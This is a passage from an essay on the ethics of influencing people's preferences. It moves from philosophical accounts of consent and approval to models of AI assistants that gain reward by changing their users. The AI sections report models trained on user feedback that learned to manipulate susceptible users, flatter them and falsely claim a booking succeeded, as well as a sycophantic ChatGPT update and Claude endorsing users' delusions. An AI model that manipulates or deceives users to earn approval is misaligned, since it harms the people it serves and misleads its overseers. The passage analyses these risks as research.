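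Chwang answers the objection about manufactured approval in the same way. A mad scientist who brainwashes people gets no permission from them, whether he makes them agree beforehand or approve afterwards. If a victim held a different opinion before the brainwashing, Chwang thinks that opinion should count for more. He admits that this doesn't help with children raised in a cult, who never had the chance to form a different opinion. He also can't reject all approval produced by an upbringing, because ordinary parents instil the values by which their children later approve of them. He concludes that the approval's force depends on how the act led to it, and in particular on whether that process bypassed the person's reason. He leaves the details for others to work out.

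This parity is convincing for most acts, but a change of preferences differs because it can itself produce the approval. Someone who brainwashes a patient into agreeing to surgery has to do something to her besides the surgery, and we can object to that separately. Someone who changes a person's values may not need that extra step. Beth judges the brainwashers by values they gave her, whereas the man on the bridge judges the officer by values that the seizure didn't change.

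An influencer who acts because he expects approval is relying on approval that his own influence will produce. He is like a borrower who offers to repay a bank in notes he printed himself, which no bank would accept. The better he is at changing people, the more confidently he can expect their approval, so if a reasonable expectation of approval were enough to permit influence, the most skilful influencers would have the most permission.

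Chwang can reply that such approval doesn't count if the influencer bypassed the person's reason. But this reply doesn't cover cases in which the influencer didn't bypass it. Suppose Alice's sister says they are going to the cinema but takes her to a cookery class. Alice finds that she loves cooking and tells her sister she doesn't mind the trick. Her approval comes from having tried cooking, and nothing seems wrong with it. She has given up her complaint, but it doesn't follow that her sister was entitled to lie. Chwang himself suggests that subsequent consent may be a kind of forgiveness. People forgive only when they think they have been wronged, whereas prior consent means that there was never anything to complain about.

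Chwang's hardest case is Don Juan, who has sex with women who refuse because he correctly expects them not to mind afterwards. Chwang accepts that this is rape but attributes this to special rules about sex. Even a woman who agreed yesterday can refuse today, and her refusal outweighs her earlier consent. A man who changes his mind about selling his Beatles albums has much weaker protection. Sun rejects irrevocable consent to bodily interference and also doubts that later consent could make up for an attempt to revoke it. Changing someone's values seems closer to sex than to selling albums, because an influencer who continues despite her refusal is also affecting her ability to keep refusing.

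### Better off, "as judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein also made people's own approval central, writing that nudges should make choosers better off, "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, restates this as a hypothetical question asked after the nudge. The nudge is legitimate if the person would assent to it given all the relevant evidence, as much time as she needs, and no irrational habits of thought. She has to assent to the nudge as well as to the choice, since someone who wants to make her own mistakes might be glad she ate a salad but resent being steered towards it.

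Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, accepts that the test is somewhat ambiguous and sorts cases into three classes. In the easiest class, people already know what they want. Luke, for example, has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets, so his doctor texts him reminders, which he is glad to get. Sunstein compares this to a GPS device, which finds the route to a destination the driver has chosen.

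Sunstein's next class of cases involves people who struggle with self-control. Ted wishes he had never started smoking but can't stop. His government then requires pictures of diseased smokers on cigarette packets. Ted can't bear to look at them, so he quits. He approves both before and after the change, as Alice does in the variant where she asks to lose her craving. Robert Sugden had doubted that many people would admit to such a problem, so Sunstein asked about 200 people online, in what he calls a preliminary test, and 70% said they had some self-control issue.

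In Sunstein's remaining class of cases, a nudge creates or reverses the preference people use to judge it. Mary prefers whichever health plan is her default, whether it is a cheap one with limited cover or an expensive one with better cover. Jonathan liked talking on the phone while driving until some vivid warnings stopped him, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. Asking Mary afterwards doesn't tell an official which default to give her, because she will be content with either.

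Sunstein thinks the test is still useful here because it rules out options people would dislike even after the nudge. To choose among the rest, he would look directly at people's welfare or at what informed people pick when they choose actively. He isn't entirely comfortable with this, and recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the test is also indeterminate for transformative experiences, such as those that change a person's core values, because people might be happy with their choices either way. For example, a man may be a contented parent if someone nudges him towards having children, and just as contented without them if someone nudges him the other way. Paul and Sunstein suggest that facts about welfare might settle such cases, though they see serious questions about whether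 the goods in two such different lives can be measured on a common scale. Until something settles them, the person doing the nudging can choose the outcome he prefers for his own reasons and still pass the test.

### Asking twice

Pettigrew thinks the test can give a wrong answer as well as no answer. He returns to the man who prefers his child-free life but knows he would come to love an adopted child. In the case he calls Happy Parent, the government nudges this man into adopting. The man is soon glad of it, so the nudge passes the test. Yet the government has steered him towards an end he didn't have, while knowing that this would change his ends.

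The philosopher Elizabeth Harman had criticised a first-person version of the same reasoning in 2009, in which someone does something because they expect to be glad they did it. This isn't good reasoning in general, though it seems sensible when a man on his sofa on a winter's night uses it to make himself go for a run. Pettigrew shows this by adapting one of Harman's examples. Deborah wants a baby and has a virus that will be gone in three months. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. But once she had that child, she would love them and wouldn't wish for the different child she could have had by waiting. She can therefore predict that she would be glad not to have waited, but that is a bad reason not to wait.

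Deborah's later gladness depends on her attachment to someone who exists only because of what she did. People can be attached to their values in a similar way. A convert who loves his new faith is glad somebody converted him, because he can't imagine wanting to be without it. His gladness may show how much the faith means to him, but it is weak evidence that the missionary treated him well.

The natural remedy is to ask both before and after, and to approve a nudge only if the answer is yes each time. This correctly rules out nudging Deborah to conceive now. It would also protect the man in Happy Parent, who says no beforehand. Pettigrew's next case, Unhappy Parent, shows why asking twice still isn't enough. He gives these figures for how much the man values each life:

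| | Happy Parent | Unhappy Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Staying child-free, as he values it now | 12 | 120 |
| Being a parent, as he values it now | 8 | 128 |
| Staying child-free, as he would value it once a parent | 4 | 8 |
| Being a parent, as he would value it once a parent | 128 | 12 |

In Unhappy Parent, the man slightly prefers parenthood now, by 128 to 120. As a parent he would still prefer it, by 12 to 8, so he approves both before and after the change. But he would value his life as a parent at only 12, whereas without children he would have valued his life at 120, with slight regret about not having them. His approval doesn't show how much less he values his life, because each time he compares the two lives by his outlook at that moment.

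If a friend explained all this to the man and he still asked for help to become a parent, his consent could be valid, even if it was unwise. But in Unhappy Parent nobody has told him about the nudge, so the people steering him can't claim he chose to take the risk.

### Averaging across selves

Pettigrew keeps the idea of asking twice, but he bases the answers on his weighted average of the values that a person's successive selves put on a life. He calls each self's value a local utility and the weighted average the person's global utility. For Pettigrew, a nudge is legitimate if her global utilities favour it both before and after the nudge.

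Suppose the man gives his present self three times as much weight as his future self. Before the nudge, the averages are:

- Happy Parent: adopting scores (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 128) = 38, and staying child-free scores 12.
- Unhappy Parent: adopting scores (¾ × 128) + (¼ × 12) = 99, and staying child-free scores 120.

The test now rules out the nudge in Unhappy Parent, as Pettigrew wanted. It permits the one in Happy Parent, because afterwards the man's average also favours adopting if he gives more weight to his self at that time. This is surprising, since that nudge was the original reason for doubting Thaler and Sunstein's test. Pettigrew accepts the result because the man's own considered way of weighing his life favours it.

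The result depends heavily on how much the man would love being a parent. With these figures, adopting scores higher once his future self has more than a thirtieth of the weight. By the same arithmetic, an influencer who could make someone ecstatic enough about a new life would pass whenever that person gave their future self any weight. Averaging also requires that the parent's 128 and the child-free man's 12 measure value on the same scale, which is a strong assumption when the two selves disagree about what is valuable.

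Pettigrew thinks a person choosing the weights must normally give some weight to every self, except one whose values she finds morally abhorrent. She may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for her, or to a future self whom the decision will affect most. Within these limits, she is free to give less weight to a self in whom she doesn't recognise herself. Two people with identical local utilities can therefore reach opposite answers without either making a mistake.

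An outsider has to discover these weights. Pettigrew suggests listening to what the person says, looking at her past choices, and considering what other people say and do. If a man says he can't recognise himself in the parent he would become, he is probably giving that parent little weight. But many people have never decided how much their future selves should count. For them, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only on strong evidence of how they would set the weights if they thought about it.

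Pettigrew sets this limit because he objects to letting a government shape its citizens' ends. He compares this to party propaganda in schools, and extends the worry to any actor with great power over a person's life. On an account of autonomy that requires only reflective endorsement, nudging someone into parenthood needn't violate their autonomy, since they later endorse the ends they have acquired. But Pettigrew's objection doesn't depend on a violation of autonomy, so it stands even if everyone who went through the change approves of it.

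### What a person would have agreed to

Under both Pettigrew's test and Thaler and Sunstein's, a nudger can act without asking the person, as long as he works out what she would say. This is close to relying on hypothetical consent, which is consent a person didn't give but would have given if asked under stated conditions. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, starts with two reasons for thinking hypothetical consent worthless. One is that it is no substitute for actual consent, just as it doesn't help a thirsty person that there would have been water in other circumstances. The other is that it seems to add nothing to the justification for acting. If an unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion because she wants to live, her wanting to live already seems to justify the transfusion.

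Enoch uses imaginary patients to defend a limited role for hypothetical consent. Two of them are unconscious. One is a Christian Scientist who would refuse a transfusion because of her faith, and the other is a man who would refuse one because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks a doctor may give the man the transfusion, but that giving it to the Christian Scientist is more troubling. What they would choose if conscious doesn't explain the difference, because both would refuse. Nor does what they would choose if rational, because we can suppose that reason would rid her of her faith as well as him of his fear.

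Enoch rejects the idea that the two cases differ because the man will be glad when he wakes and the woman will be upset. Her religion might forbid receiving a transfusion but not teach that it is bad to have had one, so she might be perfectly happy afterwards. The doctor would still have treated her in a more troubling way than he treated the man, so if Enoch is right, her later contentment can't undo the wrong.

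He himself explains the difference by the depth of the commitment. Using Harry Frankfurt's idea of higher-order desires, he says that the woman identifies with her faith, so overriding it is an assault on her self, while the man would happily be rid of his fear. This also answers the charge that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. The doctor holds back because she is deeply committed to refusing, not because of Christian Science itself, which he may think is nonsense. His reason would be the same if she were a Jehovah's Witness.

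A transfusion leaves the patient's faith intact, but a treatment that changed her values might remove it. Her doctor would then have to decide whether to consult the commitments she has before the treatment or those she will have after it. Enoch doesn't discuss this, but his explanation seems to support consulting the earlier ones, because those are the ones the treatment would undermine.

Enoch then separates two concerns people have when they speak of autonomy. Non-alienation means living by one's deep commitments, and sovereignty means having the last word on matters that are one's own. He imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt at dinner because she is worried about his health. He tells her that he understands the risk and wants the salt anyway. If she still refuses, she overrides a decision that was his to make, though she threatens none of his deep commitments. It doesn't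 matter that he would have decided differently under other conditions. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can therefore answer a concern about alienation but not one about sovereignty.

Later approval seems to have the same limit. Even if he finds that the soup was delicious without salt, his daughter has overruled him. Enoch also mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your borrowing it without asking. The brother who read his sister's diary overrode her sovereignty in the same way.

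When a person can't be consulted, as with an unconscious patient, Enoch thinks that sovereignty matters much less. An influencer who talks every day with the person he wants to change can't use that excuse, because he has the opportunity to ask.

### Defending a choice one never made

Anyone who relies on later approval also needs to know whether the person reports it accurately. Psychologists have found that people will sincerely defend choices they never made, an effect called choice blindness. In the first experiment, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in *Science* in 2005, 120 people looked at fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each. In some trials, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. In three others, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph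 and asked the same question. Participants detected no more than 26% of these switches. When they missed one, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to a feature, such as earrings, that only the face in front of them had.

People may not care much about faces on cards, so the same group tried jam and tea instead. In a supermarket, 180 shoppers tasted pairs of jams or smelled pairs of teas, then sampled their favourite again. Some of the jars had secret compartments that let the researchers swap the contents. Hall and colleagues reported in 2010 that the shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps.

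In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg turned to moral attitudes, asking 160 people to rate their agreement with statements about moral principles or current issues. A trick in the form then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings in place, so someone who had agreed with a statement now appeared to agree with its opposite. When the researchers asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals, and many argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said. In a similar study before the 2010 Swedish election, voters corrected no more than 22% of the answers the researchers had altered.

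Some of these people may have noticed and kept quiet out of politeness. But Strandberg and colleagues found in 2018 that the effects can outlast the conversation. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, they altered people's answers on political issues. Participants in the first experiment corrected only about half of the alterations. The researchers asked for new ratings later in the session and again a week afterwards, and attitudes had moved towards the false answers both times. The shift was considerably larger among people asked to give arguments for the altered answer than among those who had only confirmed it.

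In these experiments, giving reasons for an attitude helped to create it. Philosophers usually treat the ability to give such reasons as a sign that a person endorses the attitude, but someone who explains fluently why she is glad to have changed may be forming her endorsement as she speaks. That endorsement may still have value, since she may hit on good reasons, but it is poor evidence of what she thought before anyone asked.

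The experiments don't show that people will accept just any account of themselves. Participants often did catch the alterations, they had no reason to suspect a trick, and a week is short compared with the time over which values usually change. Nobody has shown that a committed socialist would defend a form recording him as a lifelong conservative. People are more likely to accept a false account of attitudes they have never had to state precisely, or that they know mainly from someone else's record. If Alice told her assistant in March that she wanted to keep her Friday burgers, and in June it showed her a summary that left this out, she might well explain why she had wanted to give up burgers altogether. A copy of her original message would let her check the summary.

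## AI assistants that can change the preferences they serve

A person's approval of a change is weak evidence when the change itself produced the approval. An AI developer can create this problem unintentionally by training an assistant to seek its users' approval. The training then rewards the assistant for anything that raises approval, whether it helps users better or makes them easier to please. Carroll and colleagues, who introduced the Alice example, built a mathematical model for working out when such an assistant has an incentive to change the person it serves.

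### A person whose ratings can change

Engineers often use a Markov decision process, or MDP, to describe a system that makes a series of decisions. At each step, the world is in some state, and the system takes an action that leads with some probability to a new state. A reward function scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score. In an ordinary MDP, the reward function never changes. This suits chess, where a win is worth the same no matter when it comes.

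Carroll and colleagues allow the reward function to change. Their dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- S is the set of states the outside world can be in.
- Θ (theta) is a set of reward parameters. Each θ stands for a state of mind that affects how the person rates things.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the transition function. It gives the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ if the world is in s, the person is in θ and the system takes action a.
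- R_θ(s, a, s′) is a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

The transition function describes how both the world and the person change, so the assistant can order Alice's dinner and alter what she will want tomorrow with a single action. Each θ has its own reward function, so Alice's preferences at one time can be used to evaluate any step, including those she takes when her preferences are different. For example, her preferences at breakfast can be used to evaluate the burger she will crave at midnight.

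In this model, a state of mind θ includes beliefs, moods and hunger as well as preferences, because the methods developers use to learn people's ratings capture all of these together. A change in θ may therefore reflect a change in what Alice values, or only a change in her beliefs after reading her test results.

To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare the system's policy with an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing at every step. A policy influences the person if it changes her likely sequence of states of mind from what it would be under inaction. A goal creates an incentive to influence her if every policy that best achieves the goal does so. This definition doesn't require intention, so it avoids the dispute about whether a machine can have one. It also counts side effects. If developers reward an assistant only for varied replies, and the variety happens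 to unsettle Alice, the goal has created an incentive to influence her.

The definition depends on what counts as inaction, which is unclear for an assistant. It might mean staying silent or giving plain answers without encouragement. In a news recommendation example, the paper treats showing ordinary news as inaction and describes this choice as somewhat arbitrary. A cheerful reply to Alice could count as influence under one definition of inaction but not another.

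### When changing Bob pays

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he has his own outlook at the next step. He starts with his own outlook, and he rates the system's actions as follows:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
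| Bob with his own outlook | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the developers want to maximize the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time of each step. With one step, doing nothing scores 10 and showing him the material scores −100, so the system does nothing. With two steps, doing nothing both times scores 20, showing him the material twice scores 0 (−100, then 100), and mixing the two actions scores even lower, so the system again does nothing.

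With three steps, doing nothing earns 30, but showing Bob the material every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the best policy now turns him into a conspiracy theorist. In general, n steps of inaction earn 10n and n steps of influence earn 100n − 200. Influence earns more whenever there are three or more steps, because Bob's objection counts only once while his enthusiasm counts at every later step.

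Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simpler cases, in which a person has two possible outlooks and can't return to the first after leaving it. If her long-run average rating would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, the best policy over a long enough period always changes her. Any initial loss, however large, matters less as the period grows.

Planning over shorter periods removes some of these incentives but can create others. A system that considers only the next click may do best with clickbait, because it ignores the trust that users lose later. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason. But a longer period may also give the system an incentive to get people addicted. Even a recommender that picks one video at a time can end up choosing as if it had planned the whole session. Under idealised conditions, this happens if it picks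 each video by predicting how long the viewer will stay for the whole session and is repeatedly retrained on the results.

The total can favour influencing a person even when both her original and changed selves prefer inaction. The paper shows this with a second set of numbers, in reply to the defence that Bob really is better off as a conspiracy theorist if his later ratings are accurate. A person rates inaction 5 and influence 0 with her original outlook, and inaction 25 and influence 20 with her changed one. Over two steps, inaction earns 5 + 5 = 10, while influence followed by inaction earns 0 + 25 = 25. Influence gets the higher total because the changed person rates everything higher.

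This total makes sense only if the two versions use the same scale, which Pettigrew's averaging also requires. The developers can't fix the problem by letting Bob lower his score from −100 to, say, −10,000, because the conspiracy theorist can then raise his own 100, and neither has a reason to stop.

### Whose approval to count

Adding up current ratings is one way to decide which version of a person judges what happens. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives. They test them on Bob and on Derek, whom they adapt from a case in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him to write. If it did, he would become a poet and hate it. The main objectives give these results:

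| Whose ratings count | What happens to Bob | What happens to Derek |
|---|---|---|
| His current self at each step | Becomes a conspiracy theorist, given three steps or more | Left alone |
| His final self, looking back | Becomes a conspiracy theorist, even with one step | Pushed into poetry, then allowed to stop at the last step |
| His initial self | Left alone | Pushed into poetry and kept there |
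| The self he would have been unaided | Left alone | Pushed into poetry and kept there |
| Every self he could become, unanimously | Left alone | Left alone |

Judging an assistant's actions by the user's final preferences gives the assistant a reason to aim for later approval. With a single step, showing Bob the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates that choice 100 in retrospect, whereas if the assistant does nothing, he rates that 10. His original objection has no effect on either rating. Derek's result is odder because he presumably regains his ambition once he stops writing, and so approves in retrospect of poetry he hated while he was writing it.

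Relying on the initial self looks safer if Bob starts with his own outlook, because the system seems to have no reason to change his preferences when later ones don't count. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences, the best policy for satisfying them is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later drifts back to his old views, the system returns him to the recorded ones. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again every month may not fix this, because once the system has kept him in one outlook, he will probably ask to stay there.

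A system can also change someone in order to satisfy his initial preferences. Derek initially wants to be a poet, so the assistant makes him one, and from then on he rates his life at −10 per step.

In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the assistant frightens him about dehydration until he aims for three. He now drinks two, as he originally wanted. His initial self would rate this at 0, up from −1, but he is now anxious and rates it at −5. Alice originally asked for help with her health, so an assistant that frightened her into eating lentils could report the same kind of success.

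Using the ratings a person would have given unaided avoids locking him into his starting point, because people also change on their own. It doesn't help Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet. It also rules out helping people develop in ways they wouldn't have managed alone, which is what they want from a teacher or a therapist, and what Alice wants in the variant. A stricter objective forbids any departure from the unaided path, which leaves the system with nothing to do in most of the paper's examples.

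Developers could instead privilege one version of the person, such as the fully informed one, but then somebody has to decide which version deserves it. Another suggestion is to treat the person's state of mind as part of the state of the world and use a single reward function for both. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary MDP can represent any of these objectives, but someone still has to choose the objective and, with it, whose approval counts.

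### Requiring every self to agree

The last row of the table is the paper's own proposal. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person who could come about rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the total expected utility of policy π over the whole period, as judged by version θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which no other passing policy is better for one version without being worse for another.

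This rule protects Bob's original self. He rates three steps of inaction at 30. If the system shows him the material once, he rates the period at 10 + 10 − 100 = −80, so he can veto it. The conspiracy theorist he would become rates three steps of inaction at −300, but his objection has no effect because inaction always passes. The rule therefore favours how things would go without the system. That may be sensible for an untested product, but it gives Bob's original self an advantage over the later one.

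When the versions of a person disagree sharply, as in Bob's case, the rule may allow only inaction. It allows more when they agree about something. In the paper's example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the cook and the teacher all think that staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may push Taylor into either career, and the rule doesn't determine which. Whoever sets up the assistant can choose, and Taylor will be content with the outcome, as with Sunstein's Mary and her default health plan. The rule also doesn't meet Enoch's concern that people should have the last word on what is theirs to decide, because it doesn't require anyone to ask Taylor.

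Charlie's case is worse for the proposal. The policy the paper lists for him under this rule is to frighten him into aiming for three units, though Carroll and colleagues mark it as hard to assess. The policy passes because each version of Charlie rates the outcomes with his own level of worry held fixed. The calm Charlie sees a man drinking the right amount, and the anxious Charlies are anxious whatever he drinks, so they also prefer him to drink more. None of them rates the change from calm to anxious that the assistant caused.

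### The same numbers in a different story

Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and on the couch, scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge energises her, after which she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Without another nudge, she becomes tired again.

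Many people would say that the energised Diana is the better judge of her trainer, and that Bob's original self is the better judge of the conspiracy theories. If they are right about both, no rule based only on the numbers can give the right answer in both cases, because the numbers are the same. Such a rule would either allow the influence in both cases, radicalising Bob, or in neither, leaving Diana on the couch. Carroll and colleagues aren't certain about Diana, since she may have good reason to want some peace, and nudging her against her wishes could be paternalistic.

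They also concede that the result depends partly on leaving morally relevant facts out of the model. A fuller model could distinguish the two cases. But to build one, developers would have to identify every relevant fact in every situation an assistant might meet, and get people to express those facts in their ratings.

Neither story includes what the person had asked for. If Diana signed up for the trainer last week and told it to ignore her excuses, nudging her is much easier to defend, just as Mary may stop Peter from eating his steak. A DR-MDP could include her request in the state, but the request would make no difference unless some rule gave it weight. To decide how much weight it should have, developers would need to answer the usual questions about consent, such as whether she was free to cancel and whether she had agreed to be shamed.

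### Rating the change itself

Franklin and colleagues think that any framework for the ethics of preference change needs second-order preferences. They add preferences about how one's preferences form, which they call preference-change preferences. An objection to hidden conditioning is one example. An assistant that knew only of Alice's wish to stop craving burgers might conclude that any method of ending the craving was acceptable.

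They also argue that developers can't avoid second-order preferences by serving an idealised version of the user, such as one who is calm, informed and free from pressure. Choosing those conditions already assumes the user would want the preferences she has when calm to take priority.

This information is difficult to get. Franklin and colleagues report that recommender systems mostly infer preferences from behaviour, and that platforms have largely stopped using stated ratings because behaviour better predicts what people will do next. But a woman who orders burgers and wishes she didn't want them behaves the same way as one who simply likes them. Behaviour also shapes preferences. If a platform steers someone towards a video and then treats her click as evidence of what she likes, it may strengthen a taste and then use that taste to justify recommending similar videos.

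Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that people can rate a move from one state of mind to another. Judging by Bob's example, this wouldn't be enough. Suppose he could also rate becoming a conspiracy theorist at −1,000, on top of his existing ratings. If the developers still add up the ratings given at each step, n steps of influence score 100n − 1,200, while inaction scores 10n. Influence scores higher from the fourteenth step onwards. His objection only delays this result, because enough later satisfaction can outweigh any fixed penalty.

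To protect Bob, the developers would have to treat his second-order preference as a limit on what the system may do, rather than as another amount to add. People ordinarily treat a refusal of consent this way, however grateful they expect the person to be later. But the developers would still have to decide when Bob could lift the limit. If he could lift it at any time, the system might influence him to do so. If he could never lift it, he would be bound by his earlier preference, as the young Russian nobleman wanted his older self to be.

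### Standards for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace these difficulties to the idea that aligning a system means making it satisfy preferences. Training an assistant to maximise a user's rewards assumes that her preferences stay the same, cover every comparison, and don't depend on context or on other people. Once her preferences change, it is unclear what being aligned with her means. They also argue that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from their reasons and values, and that some values can't be measured on a single scale. If so, Bob may have made up his rating of −100 only because he was pressed for a number.

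They would judge a system built for one task by the standards of that task, and a general-purpose assistant by the ideal of a good assistant. This could explain why Bob and Diana seem so different, regardless of who would give the higher rating afterwards. Urging tired clients to exercise is part of a trainer's job, but feeding people conspiracy theories is not part of a news service's job, even if some readers come to love them.

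The approach works less well when the role itself includes changing people. For example, the ideal of a good assistant doesn't settle whether Alice's assistant may make her ashamed, because good human helpers disagree about shame. They usually find out what the person will accept. Standards that companies, users and the public have negotiated could rule out some methods for everyone, but they don't show that Alice has agreed to any of the remaining methods.

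### What happens when developers train on users' ratings

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers train the assistant to produce replies that this model scores highly. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF resembles relying on the final self, because people judge a reply after it has affected them. The assistant can therefore earn a better score by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding unwelcome information. The resemblance depends on several simplifying assumptions, including that the raters are the assistant's users. Raters are often paid annotators, so the incentive is to influence the annotators, and it affects users only indirectly.

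The link is more direct if users rate their own conversations. The training then comes close to relying on the user's current self at each step if she rates every reply, or on her final self if she rates the whole conversation at the end.

In 2024 Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used users simulated by other language models, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models learned to encourage harmful habits and to claim that a booking had gone through when it hadn't. Even when only 2% of the users responded well to such tactics, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with the rest. Extra safety training and filtering out bad replies with another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation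 in others.

These experiments show that training on approval can teach a model to pursue approval by bad means. They don't show that a model trained this way can change what people value, because the simulated users had only instructions about how to respond and no values to change. The models were also small by current standards.

A milder version of the problem soon appeared in a commercial product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published in May, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

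Companies still use users' reactions as training data. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Eric Han and colleagues at Meta trained a model to predict which replies would get a "love" reaction, which shows only that a user liked the reply. They then used these predictions as a reward in training an assistant, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, love reactions rose by 28%. They also found that the assistant could exploit this reward, so they had to balance it carefully against the others.

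In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) goes further and argues that models should learn continuously from each user's ratings, corrections and engagement, partly because people's preferences change and a reward model built from a fixed set of comparisons can't keep up. She accepts that personalisation risks value lock-in and psychological manipulation, but thinks safety limits that apply to everyone can keep these risks manageable. Her position paper reports no experiments testing whether such limits would work.

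Personalised training could serve Alice much better than training on an average of strangers' preferences. It would also mean that the assistant influences the same person who rates it, which is the situation Carroll and colleagues model. Gârbacea says the main difficulty of continuous learning is separating a user's stable preferences from passing noise. But a preference that the assistant has produced may also be stable. If Alice's ratings rise steadily for six months, the assistant may have adapted to her or she may have adapted to the assistant, and its developers can't tell which from the ratings alone.

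## What repeated use of AI does to people's values and judgement

To find out whether Alice has changed after six months of rising ratings, someone has to study Alice as well as the ratings. Researchers have begun to study people who use chatbots, but they measure different things. They might measure one of Alice's values (whether she still cares about her health), one of her beliefs (how much salt she thinks a burger contains), her dependence on the assistant (how upset she would be to lose it) or her satisfaction with it (how much she enjoys talking to it). Most of their results concern beliefs, dependence and satisfaction, none of which can substitute for a measurement of values.

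### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that an assistant was displacing people's own judgement. They analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. To protect users' privacy, language models, rather than the researchers, read the conversations. A small model discarded those with little bearing on the question, leaving about 110,000. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales.

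Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic, or her actions don't match her values. By values they mean lasting principles, so losing a taste for burgers wouldn't count as a change in values, but ceasing to care about her health might. In their example, someone who thinks a forest matters is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear it. A conversation with an assistant might lead her to put economic needs first under pressure she doesn't notice, which would make her value judgement inauthentic. Or she might keep her view but let the assistant write her a public comment that doesn't express it, in which case only her action would conflict with her values.

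A transcript seldom shows what a person valued beforehand, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these distortions:

- Value judgement distortion potential means that a user hands moral judgement over to the assistant. A moderate case is someone who regularly asks it what is right and wrong, and a severe case is someone who says she trusts only its ethical guidance.
- Action distortion potential means that a user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values, such as what to write to her partner.
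- Reality distortion potential means that the conversation could give her false beliefs, for example because the assistant confirms a delusion.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was less common, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

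In the worst conversations about relationships, the assistant called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Users had nearly always asked for such verdicts and rarely questioned them. The assistant wrote complete romantic messages for other users, with instructions on when to send them, and those users came back for the next message.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations (about 270 in the sample) and of distorted beliefs in 0.048% (about 720). Some users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the assistant and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted a conspiracy theory mostly kept believing it. The researchers detected no cases of actual distortion in users' value judgements.

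Sharma and colleagues graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but the increase took several months, and the people who leave ratings may also have changed. The researchers don't attribute the increase to any single cause.

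Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Their ratings were also above average where they had visibly adopted false beliefs, but well below average where the signs of distortion included regret. The ratings measure satisfaction with whole conversations, so they don't show what users would have thought of a more cautious reply. They do suggest that users' approval is an unreliable way to detect distortion, since it fell only once people had noticed something was wrong.

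### Can a model recognise an inauthentic value?

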